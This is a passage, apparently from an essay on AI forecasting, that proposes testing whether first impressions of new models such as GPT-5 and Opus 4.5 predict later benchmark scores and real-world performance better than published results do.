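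To test whether impressions contain information that the benchmarks lack, many forecasters could each record a forecast just before trying a model, just afterwards and a month later. If the forecasts drift back without any new evidence, the first reaction was probably too strong. If the people who were most impressed better predict later benchmark scores, revenue or performance on messy work than people who saw only the published results, they noticed something real. The comparison would have to include releases like GPT-5 as well as ones like Opus 4.5, because first impressions of GPT-5 led many people to think wrongly that progress had stalled.
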